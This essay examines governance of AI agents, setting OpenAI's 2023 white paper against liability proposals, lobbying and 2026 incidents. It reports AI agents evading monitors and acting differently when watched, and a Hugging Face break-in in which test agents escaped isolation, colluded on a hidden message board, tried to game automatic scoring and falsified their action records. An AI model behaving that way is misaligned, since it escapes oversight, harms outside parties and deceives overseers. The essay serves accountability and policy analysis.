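The 45 per cent comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. If those runs count as failures to escape, the rate drops to about 16 per cent. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the comparison with earlier models is worrying. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitors useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

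It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. That complicates the white paper's first practice too, because even realistic tests are a poor guide to how an agent will behave in use if it acts differently when it detects a test.

### Attributability

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, like a company's registration number, that links it to its user. The prospect of being caught may deter people from causing harm that others cannot prevent. The identifier would be optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but the other party to a financial transaction or an exchange of private data could demand it before dealing with the agent. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers. The scheme also would not help people who never deal with the agent, such as the victims of a hacker who used one to prepare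 an attack.

Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not meet even the much simpler requirement of disclosing by default to users or third parties that they are AI. A shop or bank that can't tell it is dealing with an agent has no reason to ask whose agent it is.

### Interruptibility

The user should be able to stop an agent at any time, either completely or for one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing its access to a bank account. The deployer has to build this control and should make sure that stopping an agent also stops any others it has started. The deployer and the compute provider should also be able to stop the agent, in case the user can't or won't. Shavit and colleagues also consider automatic shutdowns, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too far.

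Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of an agent that has invited two of five people to a meeting when its user shuts it down. The paper suggests that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, in this case a short program that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. For more complicated tasks, the fallback might itself have to be an agent, which somebody would then need to be able to stop. Sometimes shutting an agent down does more harm than leaving it on, for example when it is helping in a medical emergency.

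A stop button also depends on somebody deciding to press it. In the OpenAI case where a person was looking at the alert within 18 minutes, the run did not end until 2.5 hours later. Whatever the reason, an agent can do a lot in that time. The white paper's circuit breakers would act faster but would also stop some harmless agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700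 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it into passing them.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their account. They did not check the company's own report.

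The escape confirmed the white paper's warning about sandboxes. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommends sandboxing especially during development, when nobody yet knows what a system can do, and that is when these agents got out. OpenAI was testing them for dangerous abilities, which the paper also recommends. Shavit and colleagues had asked how to test a sandbox without risking the agent's escape, and had no answer.

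"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also warned that agents might undermine a user's assumption that each session starts from a "blank slate" by storing information on the internet and retrieving it in a later session. The message board similarly let agents leave information outside their own sessions, but mostly for other agents running at the same time. The white paper discusses agents communicating with each other, chiefly as a way for failures to spread, but does not mention the possibility of hundreds of them dividing up the work of an attack.

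Several of the practices were at least partly in place. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had monitoring, but the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The models also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. On default behaviour, Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. It is unclear whether any of the agents' actions needed a person's approval.

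Even OpenAI was slow to attribute the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Until then, it could not have shut them down in response to the attack, even with a reliable off switch.

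Legibility held up best. OpenAI had kept records of the agents' reasoning and actions, and the investigators used more than a thousand of these transcripts to reconstruct what had happened. The agents had tried to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. Fortunately for the investigators, the agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning.

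One incident can't show that a practice is worthless. OpenAI's monitoring failed here but worked in the case Rein describes, so the difference may lie in what each monitor covered and whom it alerted. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use, and strengthened the isolation of models under test. During a test at AISI, agents with internet access acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. These changes at OpenAI and AISI all strengthen practices on the 2023 list. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

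## Who should answer for harm done by an agent

Shavit and colleagues base their case for accountability on a small mishap in which a user outside Japan tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. When Shavit retold the story in April 2024, the user wanted a California roll from a local restaurant and got a non-refundable $2,000 ticket from California to Japan.

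Four parties could have prevented this. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have blocked purchases that the user had not approved. The user could have refused to let the system spend money when it was known to make mistakes. The airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Each can blame the other three, and Shavit worried that no one in particular feels obliged to prevent a harm that several parties could have prevented.

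### From shared blame to agreed practices

The reasoning comes from the economics of accident law, which treats liability as a way to get people to take worthwhile precautions. Suppose the assistant makes a $2,000 mistake once in 10,000 orders, an expected loss of 20 cents per order. A confirmation step that prevents the mistake would cost the deployer 8 cents per order, so it is worth adding. But if the four parties expect to split any loss equally, the step saves the deployer only 5 cents per order, and the deployer leaves it out. If the deployer had to cover the whole loss, the step would save it 20 cents per order, and it would add the step.

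This is why Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation, not only an AI system, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. The baseline practices would then help regulators, insurers and courts find the party that fell short. In a footnote, they distinguish the baseline from the legal standard of care, which is the care a prudent person in a party's position would take, but say that one could provide a foundation for the other.

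Shavit's real-world example was a chatbot that gave an Air Canada passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The passenger relied on this when booking, couldn't get the refund and sued. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost. Shavit thought this was obviously the right result, because nobody has a reason to fix the problem unless some human party is responsible. But the case was easy because the passenger had dealt with one company, which had put the chatbot on its own website, and nobody had to divide the blame between that company and whoever had built the model.

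The requirement that "at least one" party be accountable is very weak, since a rule that made users liable for all harm would satisfy it. The economic reasoning supports a better rule, holding responsible whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but the white paper does not say who that is.

The other gap appears when everyone has taken the proper precautions. Suppose the confirmation step catches only nine mistakes in ten. An expected loss of 2 cents per order remains, and when one of the missed mistakes harms someone, no party has skipped a precaution. The baseline then does not provide what Shavit and colleagues ask for, an accountable party for *every* uncompensated harm.

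### Liability without fault

Strict liability would close that gap by making a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so nobody would need to agree on practices before deciding who pays. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, traces one version to the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the costs of advanced AI. Shavit and colleagues cite Vladeck for a different idea, legal personhood for agents combined with mandatory insurance. They call such proposals more radical and say that all of the proposals address the same problem of incentives.

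After the Hugging Face break-in, a post titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed treating whatever an AI system does as the act of whoever deployed it. OpenAI would answer for the break-in as if it had done the hacking itself, and a person who runs an open model at home would answer for what that model does. The post applies this to criminal law too, and that part drew most of the objections. One commenter compared it to a dog bite, saying that the owner should pay the victim's medical bills but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. That seems a good reason to limit the proposal to compensation.

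Another commenter pointed out that fault-based rules can give companies a reason not to look for risks. If a company is liable only when it was careless, evidence that it knew of a risk can hurt it in court. Strict liability removes that reason because the company pays whether or not it was careless. The white paper's approach is open to this objection, particularly since its first practice is for companies to test their agents thoroughly. A baseline could address this objection by making the tests compulsory, so that failing to test counts as a fault.

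Agreed practices would still matter under strict liability. Legislators would have to choose which party pays. A deployer that had to pay would want to know which precautions work, and its insurer would want to know which ones it had taken. *Acting with AI* favours a fault-based inquiry where courts can reconstruct how a person and an agent divided the planning, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where the evidence is truly missing. It adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the records. On that view, a deployer's failure to keep a ledger of its agent's actions could count against it.

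A third option is to divide the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a 2026 Colorado law that does this for certain discrimination claims over automated decisions. Developers and deployers each bear a share according to their relative fault. A court can't work out those shares without some idea of what each party should have done, so a baseline of duties is more useful under a law like this than under strict liability. Juries may also consider the consequences of how they divide the fault. The study cites earlier research by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in places where that would bar the victim from any compensation. The places may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that an agreed list of duties would not settle the shares by itself.

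### Who writes the baseline

OpenAI has an interest in where the duties fall because it sells access to its models. Of the seven practices, only setting default behaviours belongs mainly to the model developer. Most of the others fall to the deployer, sometimes together with the user. This division could suit OpenAI well, because its customers would carry most of the duties.

Shavit and colleagues also raise the possibility that users bear some responsibility. They ask when using a system in an unintended way makes the user responsible for the harm, and whether users should approve only actions that have a fallback. Users usually know the least about how an agent works, but once they have approved an action, everyone else can cite that approval to deflect blame.

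"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" warns that people may blame a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. It cites M. C. Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure. OpenAI also deploys agents itself, so it would have the deployer's duties for its own products. The paper's main reply is that companies cannot settle questions of responsibility alone. Shavit told the forum that OpenAI often isn't the deployer and is not the user, and that it didn't know the answers. Others may still not have an equal say, since whoever writes the first draft usually shapes the discussion, but the paper's reply gives outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to.

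### Whether careful firms would win

The white paper doesn't oblige anyone to follow its practices. An audience member asked Shavit how people could get such frameworks adopted without enforcement, and he was fairly optimistic. He said the state has to require testing for dangerous abilities, because customers don't choose products on that basis. He thought agents were different because a careless deployer gives its own users a worse experience, so they complain to their friends and the company loses money. He imagined a "Yelp for agents", where firms could also show which safeguards they had adopted.

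The white paper he was presenting is more pessimistic. Besides the fear that price competition will lead deployers to skimp on monitoring, it describes an adoption race among software companies. AI systems write code quickly but occasionally leave serious security flaws. A company that thinks its rival is using these systems without supervision feels pressure to do the same, and soon every company's code is open to attack, although each would have preferred to go slower.

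Both accounts can be right about different harms. Reputation works when customers can see a failure and connect it to the product. In the invented example above, a customer who places 50 orders a year would experience the $2,000 mistake about once in 200 years, too rarely to judge the agent from personal experience. A review site covering a million orders would record about 100 such mistakes, which supports Shavit's case. But a review site wouldn't help with a security flaw that stays hidden until somebody exploits it, or with a scam whose victims never chose the agent. For those harms, careful firms need a law or a liability rule that stops careless ones from undercutting them.

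### Harms that no single party causes

Shavit and colleagues expect four "indirect impacts" when many people use agents, and they think the seven practices can only partly address them. One is adoption races. Another is the loss or weakening of jobs, along with larger gains for the people and firms best placed to use agents. Workers would still lose their jobs even if every deployer ran its agents flawlessly.

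The third is a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. Computer security relies partly on human staff who respond to incidents, and they can keep up partly because the number of human attackers is limited. If agents automate attacks faster than defence, staff will no longer keep up, but if agents make defence easier instead, security will improve. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" does not predict which will happen.

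The fourth is correlated failure, in which many systems with similar training or shared infrastructure fail together. A lender's loan-approval chatbots might fail 1 per cent of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. If a common fault stops all the chatbots at once, the employees suddenly have a hundred times their usual work, and lending halts. Anyone who had asked for more staff beforehand would have struggled to justify the cost, because the risk was not visible in ordinary operation.

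This example is hard to resolve by blaming the party that fell short, because the lender's staffing was sensible for the failures it had seen. If twenty lenders depend on the same model, each may have taken reasonable precautions for itself while together they left the public exposed. Shavit and colleagues suggest monitoring across many agents to catch such problems early, and say that fully solving them needs cooperation across industries and society.

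### Reactions to the argument

Searches for responses from December 2023 and early 2024 found very few, and none was a sustained critique of the accountability argument. A later version of *Visibility into AI Agents* (first posted in January 2024) cites the white paper for how it describes agentic systems. The citation is a sign of academic uptake more than a judgement on the white paper's merits.

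Noam Kolt's law review article *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), first posted in April 2024, quotes the white paper's sentence on accountability as recognizing an old concern that the people behind a computer system will use it as a scapegoat. Applying the law of agency naively could make this worse. Under that law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the person in charge is less likely to be liable the more independently the agent acts. An operator could then escape liability by failing to control its AI.

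Kolt suggests looking instead at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to put things right afterwards. This means asking who had seen the safety tests, who could change the design, and who has money. The approach goes further than the white paper and would often point to the developer or deployer before the user. Kolt also warns that if specialised agents have to meet a higher standard of care than general ones, rich companies may avoid building them and leave the work to smaller firms with less money for safety.

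The law of negligence generally covers only harms that a careful person could have foreseen, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the easy case of a user who tells an agent to send an email and can foresee that it will open the email program and write a message. After hundreds of decisions, however, the user may have no idea what the agent will do next. More harms become foreseeable as the typical dangers of agents become better known, and a published list of failures and precautions, such as the white paper's, may speed this up.

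Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, raises a similar concern about the Hugging Face incident. Singh argues that describing the agents as "going rogue" presents their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed the break-in. In Singh's view, builders and deployers must maintain the limits on what agents may do, even if nobody anticipated the route an agent took. Security staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks earlier and advised that the test could continue, but the people who led the later response did not know about it.

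Responsibility can also be diffuse within a single company, which the plane-ticket example doesn't show. OpenAI had built the models, set the tasks and was running the test, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Responsibility was still diffuse because different teams each held part of the evidence. Singh wants a safety team that sees all the findings and can refuse to let a test restart. The accountable company therefore also has to name the people who are accountable within it.

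Cullen O'Keefe, one of the white paper's sixteen authors, has since proposed with several co-authors that agents themselves have legal duties, without necessarily being legal persons, and that they be built to refuse illegal orders, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. This could prevent some harm, but an agent with no money can't compensate anyone, so a person or company would still have to.

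### OpenAI's later positions

OpenAI's lobbying tests the argument harder than its research does, though the white paper never set out a company policy on liability. In April 2026 the company backed Illinois bill SB 3444. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would not cover harm that a developer caused intentionally or recklessly, and developers would have to publish a safety plan.

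OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, and that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Its rival Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors who spoke to Munis were also critical. Anat Lior said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities do not usually get such a lenient standard, and Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

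SB 3444 is technically compatible with the white paper's principle, because a deployer or user could still be accountable. But few deployers could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and a merely careless developer would owe nothing even if it had ignored every agreed practice. This undercuts the paper's reason for wanting a baseline, and does so for the largest disasters, where incentives matter most.

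OpenAI has moved towards binding rules on outside assessment. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane argued that a new stage in AI's abilities requires a new stage in policy, and that no company, industry or government can manage alone. The second argument closely resembles the white paper's. OpenAI also backed four California bills, and the governor signed two that set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits (The Star, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

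Days later OpenAI endorsed the independent checks in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) describes this as the company's first public support for a federal law requiring such checks. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says that verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's own safety framework is adequate, while a separate auditor would check that the company follows it. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor, says that the government would license the verifiers and could fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

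This is close to the white paper's idea of a baseline, with an outsider deciding whether the precautions are good enough. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification would also let insurers price the risks of advanced AI, one of the uses Shavit and colleagues had in mind. But the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's own proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Audits may prevent some harms, but they do not replace liability, because a fine paid to the government does not compensate the people an agent has already hurt.

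A court may have to consider some of these questions. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, the state's lawyers may well quote the 2023 white paper's warning about sandboxes.
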